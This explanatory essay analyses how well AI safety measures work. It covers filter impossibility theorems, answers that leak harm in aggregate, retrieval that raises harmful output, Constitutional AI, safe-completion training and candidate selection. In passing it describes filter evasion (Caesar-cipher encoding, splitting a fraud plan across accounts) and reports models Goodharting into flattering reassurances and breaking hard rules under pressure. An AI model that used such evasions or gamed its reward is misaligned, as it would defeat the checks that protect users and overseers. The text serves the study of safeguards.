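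A better definition would not help if recognising the harm took more computation than any filter could perform. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that such cases can exist. Their preprint later appeared at ICLR under a new title, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026).

Its theorem on output filters starts from any language model M and any prompt x. Under a cryptographic assumption, there exist a second model M′, which runs about as fast as M, and a measure of harm H′ with two properties:

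- Whenever M′ receives a harmful prompt, its output is harmful according to H′.
- No efficient filter can distinguish those outputs from the answers M gives to x.

An "efficient" filter here may run for longer than the language model itself, but not long enough to break the cryptography. The result would therefore still apply to a somewhat larger classifier.

The assumption is that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to create but take a long, fixed sequence of steps to solve, and extra processors cannot shorten the sequence. Cryptographers have plausible candidates, but the security of each depends on an unproven belief that some mathematical problem is hard.

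A companion theorem covers input filters, which screen the prompt, but only those that run much faster than the model they protect. Gluch, Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) give a practical reason for this restriction in *Lecture 18*, the notes of an MIT course. If a trusted filter were as capable as the untrusted model, a developer could use the filter in its place.

Both theorems are easy to overstate because they establish only that a troublesome model exists. Gluch and colleagues stress that the input-filter theorem does not make an arbitrary deployed model open to attack, because the malicious model in the proof is a new one built around the original. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) summed up a mathematical argument about filters by writing that such systems "can never be completely safe". That is reasonable as a statement about the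 worst case, since no fast external filter can be proven to work for every possible model and kind of harm.

The output-filter theorem is further limited because Ball and colleagues also choose the measure of harm in their proof. They acknowledge that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Their example of a hard case is a complicated business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. Working out such a plan's effects on people is much harder than noticing that an answer lists the quantities for a poisonous gas. The theorem gives no reason to expect filters to fail on easily recognised harms like the gas recipe, and it cannot supply a false acceptance rate for ordinary traffic.

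Ball and colleagues concede in their 2025 preprint that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way. But they argue that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before, and cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts through a flaw that people had regarded as a theoretical edge case. This is a good reason to take the result seriously, though a single case can't show how often this happens.

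The 2026 paper adds experiments with real classifiers. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of 1,097 jailbreak prompts, and the smaller ShieldGemma let through 79%. When the researchers encoded the prompts with a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, the figures rose to 88% and 92%. The generators then answered the unencoded prompts that had passed, and the same classifiers checked the answers. Llama Guard passed 59 to 67% of them and ShieldGemma 83 to 90%, depending on the generator. These figures count every answer that passed, harmful or not, so they are not false acceptance rates. The experiments show that two fairly small classifiers are easy to get around, but they are poor evidence for the theorem, which is about failures that no training could fix, because better training might fix the failures they found.

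The kind of harm the theorem describes would be very hard to spot in operation. It would not appear in the rejection log, and an auditor who sampled released answers would face the same computational limits as the filter. People would probably notice it only after it had done damage. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires access to the model's internals. Anthropic's newest classifiers do use the generator's internal activations, so the theorems, which cover purely external filters, don't apply to them, but this doesn't show that they are safe.

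### Harmless answers that add up

A rejection filter misses harm that no single answer contains. Somebody planning to defraud elderly people could ask for a friendly but urgent email, then for the usual wording of a bank's fraud alert, and later for the worries retired people mention most often. Each answer might be acceptable on its own. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) propose measuring what the attacker has learned from all the answers, instead of labelling each answer safe or unsafe.

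They start with a forbidden question and the probability that the attacker assigns to the correct answer. For one set of replies, the leakage is

leakage = (probability afterwards) × log(probability afterwards / probability before).

If an attacker's confidence in a dangerous answer rises from 25% to 90%, the leakage is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.25), or about 1.15 using natural logarithms. Certainty would give about 1.39, the maximum for this starting point. If the forbidden question has several dangerous answers, the formula adds up the leakage for each. It ignores growing confidence in harmless answers.

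The expected leakage is the average over the replies that the system might give. A system satisfies a limit ε for one exchange if the expected leakage never exceeds ε, whichever question the attacker asks and whatever the attacker already knew, within a stated range of starting beliefs. Glukhov and colleagues then prove a bound for k questions:

total expected leakage ≤ kε + a term for the links between exchanges.

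The extra term measures how closely each exchange is related to the earlier ones. It is zero if the model's outputs are deterministic, or independent of one another given what the attacker believed at the start. The bound assumes the safeguard has no memory of earlier exchanges, because an attacker can open a new conversation for every question.

Even without the extra term, the guarantee weakens quickly as questions accumulate. With ε = 0.05, the bound reaches 1.4 after 28 questions, which is more than the 1.39 needed to go from a one-in-four guess to certainty. From then on, the limit on each exchange no longer rules out an attacker becoming certain of the answer. This is only an upper bound, so a real attacker might learn much less from 28 answers.

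An ordinary rejection filter doesn't provide even this much, because a harm score describes the text of an answer, and a low score doesn't limit what a well-informed reader could infer from it. To establish a value of ε, the developer would have to specify what attackers might already know and find the most revealing question they could ask. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) examines a related problem, in which an adversary uses a model's harmless-looking answers to infer a yes-or-no fact about hidden text in its context.

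A reviewer who checks released answers one by one will mark each of these exchanges as a correct release. The developer can see the pattern only by looking at a user's questions together, and an attacker can make this harder by spreading the questions over several accounts. Monitoring whole accounts may also cause new false rejections, because a chemistry student can ask much the same series of questions as someone who intends harm.

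### New inputs change the error rates

The error rates from a filter's original tests may no longer hold once the generator can read web pages. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested eight open-weight models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, using 320 harmful requests and 1,405 real web pages on the same subjects. It compared four settings. In the first, the model received the request alone. In the second, it received the request with the text of a page pasted in. In the third, it was instructed to fetch a page with a tool and answer from it, as an AI agent would. In the fourth, it fetched the page first and received the harmful request only in the next message.

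GPT-4o scored every answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful. The filter was Llama Guard 3, and the researchers treated each answer it flagged as a refusal. The table shows averages over all eight models.

| Setting | Harmful answers before filtering | Harmful answers after filtering | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No web page | 24.6% | 3.6% | 7–9% |
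| Page pasted into the prompt | 37.9% | 5.0% | 14–18% |
| Agent fetches page and answers | 46.4% | 5.1% | 21–25% |
| Page first, request afterwards | 38.1% | 4.3% | 15–19% |

The filter removed most of the harmful answers in every setting, but somewhat more remained when the model worked as an agent, because the generator wrote nearly twice as many to begin with. This raised p in the residual-rate formula. The classifier caught a larger share of the agent's harmful answers, which lowered a, the false acceptance rate. Dividing the rate of harmful answers after filtering by the rate before gives a false acceptance rate of 14.6% without a web page and 11.0% for the agent.

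Meanwhile, false rejections roughly tripled. Every request in the test was harmful, and the false rejections were answers that GPT-4o scored below 3, such as a partial or cautious reply to a dangerous request. They therefore don't show that a filter would turn away a quarter of ordinary search tool users. Measuring how often that happens would require a separate test with harmless requests.

If the false rejection rate is a share of the answers below the cut-off, the gap between the settings is wider than it appears in the table. Without a web page, about 5% of the answers that pass the filter are harmful, compared with about 11% for the agent. The share of all answers that the filter rejects would double, from about 27% to 54%. A developer could hardly miss this increase in a rejection log that separates requests with retrieval from those without.

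Screening the web pages would probably not solve the problem, because many of the pages that raised the risk were harmless. Nawal and colleagues found that even pages opposing the harmful behaviour raised the average harmfulness score from 1.80 to 2.25. One model refused to write a bomb threat, but wrote a detailed one after reading a page of guidance for fire wardens on responding to such threats. Unrelated pages had no such effect. The researchers suggest that a relevant page activates harmful knowledge the model already has. Llama Guard flagged only 19% of the pages that opposed the behaviour, and 39% of those that directly enabled it.

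The effect was much smaller in some closed models. For GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, pages that argued against the behaviour raised the score by less than 0.1, excluding requests about copyright. The percentages in the table therefore should not be applied to other generators, but the measurements need to be repeated for any generator after a tool is added.

### What a refusal costs the user

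A strict threshold hurts the people whose answers it blocks. Even Anthropic's 0.05% refusal rate means 500 refusals per million queries, though some of these may be correct. The threshold may also affect some groups of speakers more than others.

*Oyster-I* (2025), a technical report from Alibaba's AAIG group, argues that refusals can be dangerous as well as annoying. Many people who ask risky questions mean no harm. Some are in distress, and others believe something false. A parent who asks about an unproven remedy for a sick child may get the same refusal as someone trying to make a chemical weapon. The parent learns nothing, and may rephrase the question until the model answers or switch to a less restricted service.

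This is plausible, but *Oyster-I* supports it with general psychological research rather than by following people after a chatbot has refused them. Its own experiments instead test whether a model can learn to give such users safe guidance. On a benchmark the group designed for this purpose, its model scored 0.56 for safety and helpfulness combined, compared with 0.61 for GPT-5, but scored higher on the safety of its answers to high-risk questions, at 94% against 79%. Neither result measures how many refused users go elsewhere or what happens to them there.

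Under a safety floor, refusing the parent would normally count as a success, because the system released nothing harmful. This test leaves out the secondary risk from what the parent does next. The developer can reduce that risk by replacing the stock refusal with a message suited to the type of harm, such as one giving the number of a poison helpline.

### The generator behind the filter

The generator keeps producing harmful drafts at the same rate as before the filter was added, unless the developer also trains it to suit the filter. The developer pays to compute drafts that the filter then discards. More importantly, if the filter stops working, nothing else prevents those drafts from reaching the user.

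Two systems that refuse after a single rejection can release unsafe answers at the same rate even if one generates far more unsafe drafts. In the first system, half of all drafts are unsafe and the classifier passes 1% of those. In the second, only 5% of drafts are unsafe, but the classifier passes 10% of those. Both release an unsafe answer on 0.5% of requests, so testing the complete systems would not reveal the difference. If a software fault switches off the filter for an hour, half of the first system's answers will be unsafe during that time, compared with 5% of the second's. The same difference matters if someone steals the generator's weights and runs it without the filter.

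### Updating and auditing the filter separately

Keeping the filter separate from the generator also has advantages. A developer who finds a gap in the definition of harm can close it with a new classifier, without changing the generator. The new definition then applies to every answer, while a retrained generator might follow it only on questions that resemble its training data, as the models in the purple experiment did. Kim and colleagues make the related point that better definitions directly improve defences.

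Fixing a classifier by retraining it takes longer than the training itself, because somebody first has to notice the problem, and the retrained classifier then needs fresh tests on both harmless and harmful answers. Without those tests, the repair could introduce the kind of error that made the HarmBench classifier reject most of the factual answers it was given.

Auditing the filter separately from the generator is attractive because many of the most capable models are proprietary, and outsiders cannot inspect them. Ball and colleagues give this as a reason for studying filters, and note that a body outside the company might impose one. An auditor could send the filter a set of labelled answers and measure its false acceptance and false rejection rates without seeing the generator's weights.

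The auditor also needs a sample of the generator's own answers, produced with the same tools and settings that customers use, to estimate the residual unsafe rate. Ball and colleagues want auditors to examine the model's weights as well because, according to their theorem, an external filter cannot catch some harms.

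## Training a model by critique and revision

Critique-and-revise training aims to make a generator's harmful drafts rarer, whereas a rejection filter leaves them as common as before. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) trained an assistant to be harmless without asking anyone to label harmful answers. Instead of those labels, they used short lists of written principles, which they called a constitution. People still judged which answers were helpful.

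### From a harmful draft to a trained model

The process starts with a model trained only to be helpful, so it will often comply with a harmful request. Bai and colleagues gave this model 182,831 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. People wrote 42,496 of them, and a language model generated the rest.

One prompt in the paper asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, and the model's first answer offers practical tips. The system then adds an instruction to criticise that answer under a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. A typical instruction is to identify ways the answer is harmful, unethical or illegal. The model responds that it gave practical advice on committing a crime.

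The model then receives a further instruction to rewrite its answer without the harmful content. In the revised answer, it advises against theft and suggests assistance programmes or food banks for someone who can't afford groceries. The system repeats the cycle with newly drawn principles until it has four revisions.

Bai and colleagues then fine-tuned a model on the prompts paired with the revisions. The model had learned to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant. The training data included about 731,000 revised answers, four for each prompt, and about 271,000 ordinary helpful answers to keep the model useful.

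The second stage compares answers instead of rewriting them. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to a harmful prompt. Another model, the feedback model, receives both answers, a randomly drawn principle, and a multiple-choice question about which answer is less harmful. The probabilities it assigns to the two answers, such as 0.8 and 0.2, become the training label, so the label keeps some of the feedback model's uncertainty.

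The researchers trained a reward model, which the paper calls a preference model, on 182,831 of these AI comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. In the final step, reinforcement learning, the generator writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

### What Anthropic's tests measured

Crowdworkers compared the resulting models, which had up to 52 billion parameters, in open-ended conversations. At each turn two models replied, and the worker chose the better reply. The researchers collected 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, and converted them into Elo ratings. The gap between two models' ratings predicts how often workers will prefer one model's reply to the other's.

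Fine-tuning on revisions produced a model that was more harmless than the helpful-only model but less harmless than a model trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. It was also less helpful than both models. Constitutional AI produced a more harmless model than the human-labelled one only after the reinforcement learning stage. Critique and revision therefore account for only part of the method's best results, and Bai and colleagues describe them mainly as preparation for reinforcement learning.

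The researchers also wanted to make the assistant less evasive. Anthropic's earlier assistant often answered sensitive questions with a stock reply such as "I can't answer that", because crowdworkers had rewarded such replies as harmless. The new assistant was supposed to engage with the question and explain any objection. Bai and colleagues report that the final model was almost never evasive.

However, the test favoured that result, because the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The human-labelled model had learned from earlier workers, whom Anthropic had asked only to pick the more harmless answer, so it now lost comparisons for evasiveness that its training had rewarded. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the new instructions probably lowered its score. The ratings are good evidence that people prefer how the new model objects to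 harmful requests, but weaker evidence about how much less harm it does.

As a second measure, Bai and colleagues used a model trained to predict harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 4. They applied it to 256 answers to each of 64 hand-picked prompts. The average score fell during training for both the Constitutional AI model and the human-labelled model, though they warn that the scale may be poorly calibrated. The average doesn't give the residual unsafe rate, because an average of 0.5 could mean that half the answers score 1 and the rest 0, or that one in eight scores 4 and the rest 0. An Elo rating doesn't give that rate either, so neither measure can establish that a model meets a safety floor.

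Too much reinforcement learning made the models worse. Some became overly harsh towards people who sent harmful prompts. Others told users "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in most of their answers. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model firmly rejected the idea and then assured the user that they were worthy exactly as they were. Bai and colleagues call this Goodharting, after the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it.

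The researchers had some success with remedies. They rewrote principles to discourage accusatory answers and used 16 principles instead of one when labelling comparisons. In one version of the method, the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, and its stated confidence in every verdict was close to 100%. Limiting that confidence to between 40% and 60% produced less extreme answers.

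### What the training guarantees and why developers use it

After critique-and-revise training, a developer can claim only that a particular judge found fewer harmful answers to a particular set of prompts than before. The training doesn't add a check on each answer before the user sees it, so a model with excellent test results can still give a dangerous answer.

A system without a classifier has a = 100% and r = 0 in the residual-rate formula from the discussion of filters, so its residual unsafe rate is p, the generator's own unsafe rate. Training can reduce the residual rate only by lowering p. In the earlier example, half the drafts were unsafe and the filter released an unsafe answer on 0.5% of requests. To match that filter, training would have to cut the generator's unsafe rate a hundredfold, from 50% to 0.5%.

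The case for the training is still strong. A filter could only have withheld the shoplifting tips, whereas the trained model can direct a person with no money for food to a food bank. The system needs no classifier to check answers as they are released, so it adds no delay and never cuts off an answer the user has half read. The benefit of training also remains if a filter fails or someone steals the weights, although later fine-tuning can remove much of it.

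Written principles are also easier to inspect and change than human labels. A person can read 16 principles to learn what the developer was aiming for, which is impractical with tens of thousands of preference labels. If the developer rewrites a principle, the model can generate new revisions without another round of human labelling. Bai and colleagues warn that a developer who needs less human feedback may release a model that people have not observed closely enough.

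### Replications on smaller models

Anthropic's results came from models that were large for 2022. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated the process with Llama 3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. The model criticised and revised its own answers to produce about 10,000 training examples. In the second stage, GPT-4o, a much stronger model, compared pairs of answers. Zhang then trained Llama on 5,000 of these comparisons using direct preference optimisation, which doesn't need a separate reward model.

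Zhang reports that, in relative terms, harmlessness improved by about 40% and helpfulness fell by about 9%. The share of attacks that succeeded on HeX-PHI, a set of harmful requests, fell from 71% to 42%, a relative reduction of 40.8%. That is a real improvement, but a system that still fails on about two in five harmful requests would miss almost any minimum safety standard. Zhang doesn't say who or what judged whether an attack had succeeded.

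Helpfulness, measured by the average score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, fell 9.8%, from 6.05 to 5.46. Most of the drop was in the second turn, where the score fell 19%, compared with 3% in the first. Zhang suggests that the trained model may decline to answer some toxic questions, but this explanation fits poorly with a benchmark of conversational skill and doesn't account for the larger drop in the second turn.

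A better explanation may be a fault that Zhang found in the trained model, which sometimes ended an answer by repeating polite closing sentences over and over. The model apparently learned to repeat itself from the revisions used for training, many of which contained strings of repeated emojis. In a two-turn test, a first answer that ends this way could easily spoil the second.

Zhang calls this model collapse, the decline of models trained on model-generated text, and concludes that the ability to self-improve may appear only in larger models. The experiment can't establish this, because Zhang didn't train a larger model in the same way or clean the revisions to see whether the fault disappeared. Zhang's training examples were also all answers to harmful questions, whereas Bai and colleagues included ordinary helpful ones. The uncleaned revisions or the lack of ordinary helpful examples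 might matter as much as model size.

Chacón Menke and Phan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested whether small models could criticise and revise their own harmful answers, without then training the models on the results. They disabled refusals in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters by removing one direction from the models' internal activations. Each model then answered 90 harmful prompts, criticised its answers and rewrote them.

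The two models based on Llama improved most. One of them, which had learned step-by-step reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, eliminated harmful content in several categories, though each category contained only 15 prompts. Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 improved little because their critiques often missed the harm. Some critiques even suggested ways to make a harmful answer more effective. Llama 3.1's critiques identified the harm, but its revisions only added warnings around the dangerous content.

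The differences may partly come from the procedure that disabled refusals. It barely changed the Llama-based models' scores on other tests, but it lowered Qwen-2.5's score on a test of everyday moral judgment from 73.7% to 53.7%. Guessing would score about 50% on that test. The altered Qwen almost always answered "no" when asked whether something was wrong, yet it could still identify harmful situations in multiple-choice questions. Chacón Menke and Phan infer that the model kept its knowledge of harm but failed to apply it in an open-ended critique.

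The rewriting instruction also required each model to refuse if the question itself was harmful. The model could have followed that instruction without using the critique, so a good revision doesn't prove that the critique was good.

### Whether a critic misses what the writer missed

One objection to self-criticism is that the critic will miss whatever the writer missed. A result in *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) seems to support this. The experiment uses the same question and wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3, in two versions. The error appears either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, which the model then continues.

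Tsui defines the blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after the model's own error) / (accuracy after the user's error),

where accuracy is how often the model ends up with the correct answer. If a model recovers from 80% of the errors in a user's message and only 28% of the same errors in its own reply, its blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65%. Across 14 open-weight models without special training in reasoning, the average was 64.5%.

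Tsui had planted the errors, which concerned mathematics and logic, not safety. Tsui warns that the figure doesn't estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in real use. When shown errors they had actually made and left uncorrected, but presented as someone else's, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8%. They therefore had the knowledge to catch at least that share of their uncorrected errors.

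Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, and models trained to reason at length showed little or none of it. Tsui attributes the blind spot to ordinary instruction datasets, which contain hardly any examples of a writer noticing a mistake and correcting it.

Constitutional AI differs from this experiment in two ways that should help the critic. In the critique step, the model is explicitly instructed to look for harm, while Tsui's models weren't asked to check their replies. In the comparison step, the feedback model reads both answers as quoted text inside a question, which is closer to Tsui's version with the error in the user's message. The 64.5% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often critique-and-revise training goes wrong.

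Tsui's ratio also doesn't measure the problem that the objection is about. It compares a model with itself, so an error that the model can't recognise from either source doesn't count against it. For example, if a generator doesn't know that two medicines are dangerous together, a critic with the same knowledge will approve an answer that recommends both. Starting a fresh conversation or adding the word "Wait" won't supply the missing fact.

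Separating the critic from the writer's conversation appears to help only modestly. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them under several conditions. Each review received an F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of complaints that were correct. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, statistically significantly better than the 21.7% for a second review in the original session. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, not significantly worse than the fresh session.

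That last comparison excludes one run whose records Song could not verify, and including it would have made the difference significant. Even the fresh reviewer found only 27% of the planted errors. This was a small study of accuracy in technical work, so we can't infer from it how many harmful answers a separate critic would catch.

Using a stronger critic addresses the objection better, because the critic may have knowledge that the model writing the answer lacks. Bai and colleagues tested models of several sizes on 438 pairs of answers in which the researchers had already chosen the better one. Larger models agreed with the researchers more often, and step-by-step reasoning increased agreement further. The trend suggested that models with more than 52 billion parameters would do about as well as reward models trained on several hundred thousand human preferences. Zhang likewise recommends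 having a more advanced model check a small model's revisions. However, a company training its most capable model may have no stronger critic and would then have to rely on people or on tools such as a drug-interaction database.

### Rewriting an answer before the user sees it

Critique and revision can also run at release time, on the answer a user is about to receive. In *Bloom*, Jörke, Chung and colleagues (2026) built an exercise app with a chatbot coach based on GPT-4o. Five classifiers each check every message for a particular kind of harm, such as encouraging someone to exercise through an injury or reinforcing disordered eating. If any classifier flags a message, a second prompt rewrites it, using the classifiers' reasons and the earlier conversation.

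To test the rewriting step, Jörke and colleagues put every harmful message in their benchmark through it and then reran the classifiers. On the 200 messages used to develop the system, the classifiers still flagged 1.15% after rewriting. On a separate test set, the classifiers flagged 0.18% after the researchers had corrected seven labels. Both figures are averages over ten runs, and the second reflects one message that stayed flagged in one run.

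The app rewrites a harmful message only if a classifier flags it. The classifiers caught about 98% of harmful messages in the development set and 97% in the corrected test set. At those rates, about 20 to 30 of every 1,000 harmful messages would go to users unchanged, and better rewriting would do little to reduce that number. Between 2 and 11 more would still be flagged after rewriting.

The figures for rewritten messages may also be too low, because the same classifiers triggered the rewriting and judged the result. A rewrite that replaced an obvious harm with one the classifiers couldn't recognise would count as a success. Jörke and colleagues present the results as evidence that the system reduces risk without eliminating it.

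A false rejection does less harm under release-time revision than under an ordinary filter, because the harmless message is reworded and the user still gets an answer. But the system has to run the classifiers on every message, and it doesn't have a filter's guarantee unless it also checks the rewritten message and withholds it if it fails. Jörke and colleagues don't describe such a check in the app.

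### Rewarding answers that are both safe and helpful

OpenAI's safe-completion training, which it used for GPT-5, omits the written critique but still evaluates answers against a written policy. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, OpenAI's earlier models had learned to decide from the prompt whether to comply or refuse. The o3 model gave full instructions for igniting a firework compound from a distance when the question looked like an engineering exercise, but refused when the wording sounded slightly more suspicious. GPT-5 withheld the specifications even when the question looked innocent, and instead offered safety standards and a checklist for equipment suppliers.

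In the first stage of training, a model receives a prompt with the relevant policy and reasons about which kind of answer to give. It can answer fully, give general information without operational detail, or refuse and suggest alternatives. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompt and trains the model on the reasoning and the answer, so the model learns to apply the policy without seeing it.

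The second stage uses reinforcement learning with two reward models. One scores the helpfulness of the final answer, h, from 0 to 1, and the other scores its safety, s, on the same scale. The reward is

r = h × s.

Useful alternatives count towards helpfulness, which gives the model a reason to avoid a bare refusal. Some invented scores show how the formula treats four answers to a risky question:

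| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous instructions | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| General guidance and alternatives | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Guidance with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

The first three rewards are in the order a developer would want. But the answer with too much detail gets a higher reward than the fully compliant one, because its extra helpfulness outweighs its small safety penalty. OpenAI describes the aim as maximising helpfulness while strictly following the safety policy, yet under this formula safety is strict only when a violation is serious enough to bring s close to zero. A hard rejection filter with a threshold of, say, 0.9 on the same safety score would have blocked the overly detailed answer.

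OpenAI tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four answers to each. When it compared two models that differed only in safety training, the new method improved safety on prompts whose purpose was unclear. It made little difference on clearly harmless or malicious prompts, except that safety fell slightly on malicious requests about illicit activity. The gains were larger between the released models. GPT-5 was about 9 points safer than o3 on unclear prompts and 10 points safer on malicious ones, but those models also differed in many other ways.

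Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy compared the models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. In the controlled pair, they rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the model trained to refuse more helpful in 30%. The gain in helpfulness is much clearer than the gain in safety. Reviewers still rated about one in ten of the new model's answers unsafe or borderline unsafe, far more than a 1% limit would allow.

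The remaining failures were milder. In the controlled pair, the share of answers that reviewers called clearly unsafe fell by a third. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, an automatic grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. A safety floor that counts every unsafe answer equally would not reflect this improvement.

On malicious prompts, OpenAI's automatic helpfulness score rose by more than a point on a four-point scale. Some of that gain comes from the scoring method, which gives a bare refusal the lowest mark and gives higher marks for safety information or alternatives, the same things the training rewards. The human comparisons are better evidence because the reviewers used their own judgment.

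### Whether models follow their published rules

Anthropic and OpenAI now publish long documents describing how their models should behave, called the constitution and the Model Spec respectively. Outsiders can use them to compare a model's behaviour with what its developer says it wants.

Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) automated such a comparison in *SpecEval*. Their system extracts individual statements from a developer's document, generates prompts to test each one, and uses a model from the same developer to judge the answers. Across 16 models from six developers and more than 100 statements, they found consistency gaps of up to 20%.

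Ahmed and colleagues present the test as a baseline that every model should meet. Because the judge is the developer's own, the developer can hardly dismiss a failure as the opinion of a hostile judge. A pass is less informative, because a judge built by the same company may misinterpret a rule in the same way the model does.

*BMMS* (2026) compares models on both companies' documents and focuses on hard constraints, the rules a model should never break. When pressured to break the Model Spec's hard constraints, GPT-4o violated 41.5% of them and the newer GPT-5.5 violated 31.7%. Two Claude models, whose developer had no part in writing the Model Spec, violated 22.0% and 23.2%.

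The result for GPT-4o is unsurprising because the tested version predates this edition of the Model Spec by 16 months. The result for GPT-5.5 is harder to dismiss because OpenAI released that model after publishing the document. All the models, including those from other developers, did better on Anthropic's constitution than on the Model Spec, so the two documents are not equally hard to follow. *BMMS* allows for this by measuring how much better each model does on its own developer's rules than unrelated models do. It also cautions that a model can have this advantage and still break those rules often.

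### Learning the principle or satisfying the critic

The Claude models' results on the Model Spec show that a model can follow rules fairly well even if its developer didn't train it on them. General caution may be enough to follow many of these rules. A high adherence score is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned its own developer's document.

In Constitutional AI, the generator's training data doesn't include the principles. The first stage trains the generator on prompts and finished revisions, with the critiques removed, and the second trains it using a score for its outputs. It can learn a principle only by inferring it from many examples, and the second stage will reinforce anything else that raises the score just as strongly.

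Several of Anthropic's findings suggest that the particular principle and critique mattered less than the method's name implies, and that the model relied mostly on a general ability to recognize harmful text. Bai and colleagues found that critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, although the revisions were usually less harmful anyway. In the grocery example, the model's fourth critique was that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, though nobody had mentioned children, and its fourth revision no longer included the statement that theft is illegal. For large models, asking for a revision without a critique worked nearly as well. Using more principles did not significantly change harmlessness scores, though the researchers expected it to make the answers more varied.

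The generator learned to produce the formulaic reassurances because its critic rated them highly. Anthropic's earlier assistant learned its stock refusals the same way, but from human critics. Replacing people with an AI critic therefore changes which mistakes the generator learns but does not stop it from learning its critic's mistakes.

However, the improvements also appeared in human evaluations, not just in the judgments of the critics that supplied the training signal. Crowdworkers preferred Anthropic's model, and OpenAI's reviewers preferred the safe-completion model without knowing the policy. People would probably have liked the results less if the generators had only learned to exploit quirks in the reward models. The training seems to teach something about the principle wherever the critic applies it correctly.

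The two explanations make different predictions only where the critic is wrong. A developer could collect answers that the critic approves but careful experts reject, such as medical advice that is confident and polite but recommends a dangerous dose. The developer could then measure how often the generator writes answers like these before and after training. A rise would mean the generator had learned the critic's mistakes along with the principle.

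OpenAI's method gives the generator a better chance to learn the rule because the first stage trains it on reasoning that refers to the policy. But the reward models in the second stage receive only the prompt and the final answer, so the generator can still get a high reward for an unsafe answer that they fail to detect.

Even a critic that makes no mistakes would not guarantee that the trained model follows its rules. The rule in the "purple" experiment was unambiguous, and the fine-tuned models still broke it under attack.

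## Choosing the safest of several candidate answers

A developer can also sample several answers from the generator and choose among them, without retraining it. Pure selection draws N answers to one prompt and releases the one with the lowest harm score. It uses no threshold, so N is the only setting to choose.

### What the rule guarantees

Pure selection guarantees only that the released answer scores at least as well as every other answer drawn for that prompt. If four candidates have harm scores of 0.91, 0.94, 0.95 and 0.97, the user receives the one at 0.91, because pure selection always releases an answer. A hard rejection filter with a threshold of 0.5 would have blocked all four.

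Even a perfect classifier doesn't remove this weakness. Suppose each answer to a prompt is independently unsafe with probability p. A perfect classifier always ranks safe answers ahead of unsafe ones, so the system releases an unsafe answer only if all N candidates are unsafe:

unsafe release rate = p^N.

If each candidate has a 20% chance of being unsafe, the chance that all four of four candidates are unsafe is 0.16%. If each has a 90% chance, that figure is 66%, and the developer would need 44 candidates to get it below 1%. These calculations assume the draws are independent. If the generator's settings make it write nearly the same answer every time, extra candidates help little.

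As with the residual-rate formula, a developer has to apply this one to each kind of prompt separately. Suppose p is 0.05 for 95% of prompts and 0.9 for the other 5%, the hard prompts. At N = 16, the hard prompts still lead to an unsafe release 18.5% of the time, so about 0.93% of all releases are unsafe. Raising the pooled average of 9.25% to the 16th power would give a rate of practically zero. The hard prompts cause just under half of the unsafe releases when the system draws only one answer, and nearly all of them at N = 16. Attackers look for prompts of this kind, so hard prompts could make up much more than 5% of traffic.

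### Why more candidates can make things worse

In pure selection, a classifier's mistake matters only if it changes which answer ranks first. If the classifier scores every answer 0.1 too high, the system still releases the same answer. A mistake is dangerous when it gives an unsafe answer a better score than all the safe ones.

Suppose 20% of the answers to an ordinary prompt are plainly unsafe, and the classifier always ranks these last. Another 0.1% are unsafe in a way that the classifier can't recognise, such as calm, well-written advice to take a dangerous dose, and it always ranks these first. The system releases an unsafe answer if at least one of the disguised answers turns up or if every candidate is plainly unsafe:

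unsafe release rate = (1 − 0.999^N) + 0.2^N.

For a hard prompt, with 90% of answers plainly unsafe, 0.9 replaces 0.2. The results are:

| Candidates drawn | Ordinary prompt | Hard prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.1% | 90.1% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 59.5% |
| 16 | 1.6% | 20.1% |
| 45 | 4.4% | 5.3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 63% |

The first few candidates help because they make it likely that at least one is safe. After that, extra candidates mostly raise the chance that one is a disguised answer, which the system then releases. No single number of candidates suits both prompts, since the best is 5 for the ordinary prompt and about 45 for the hard one.

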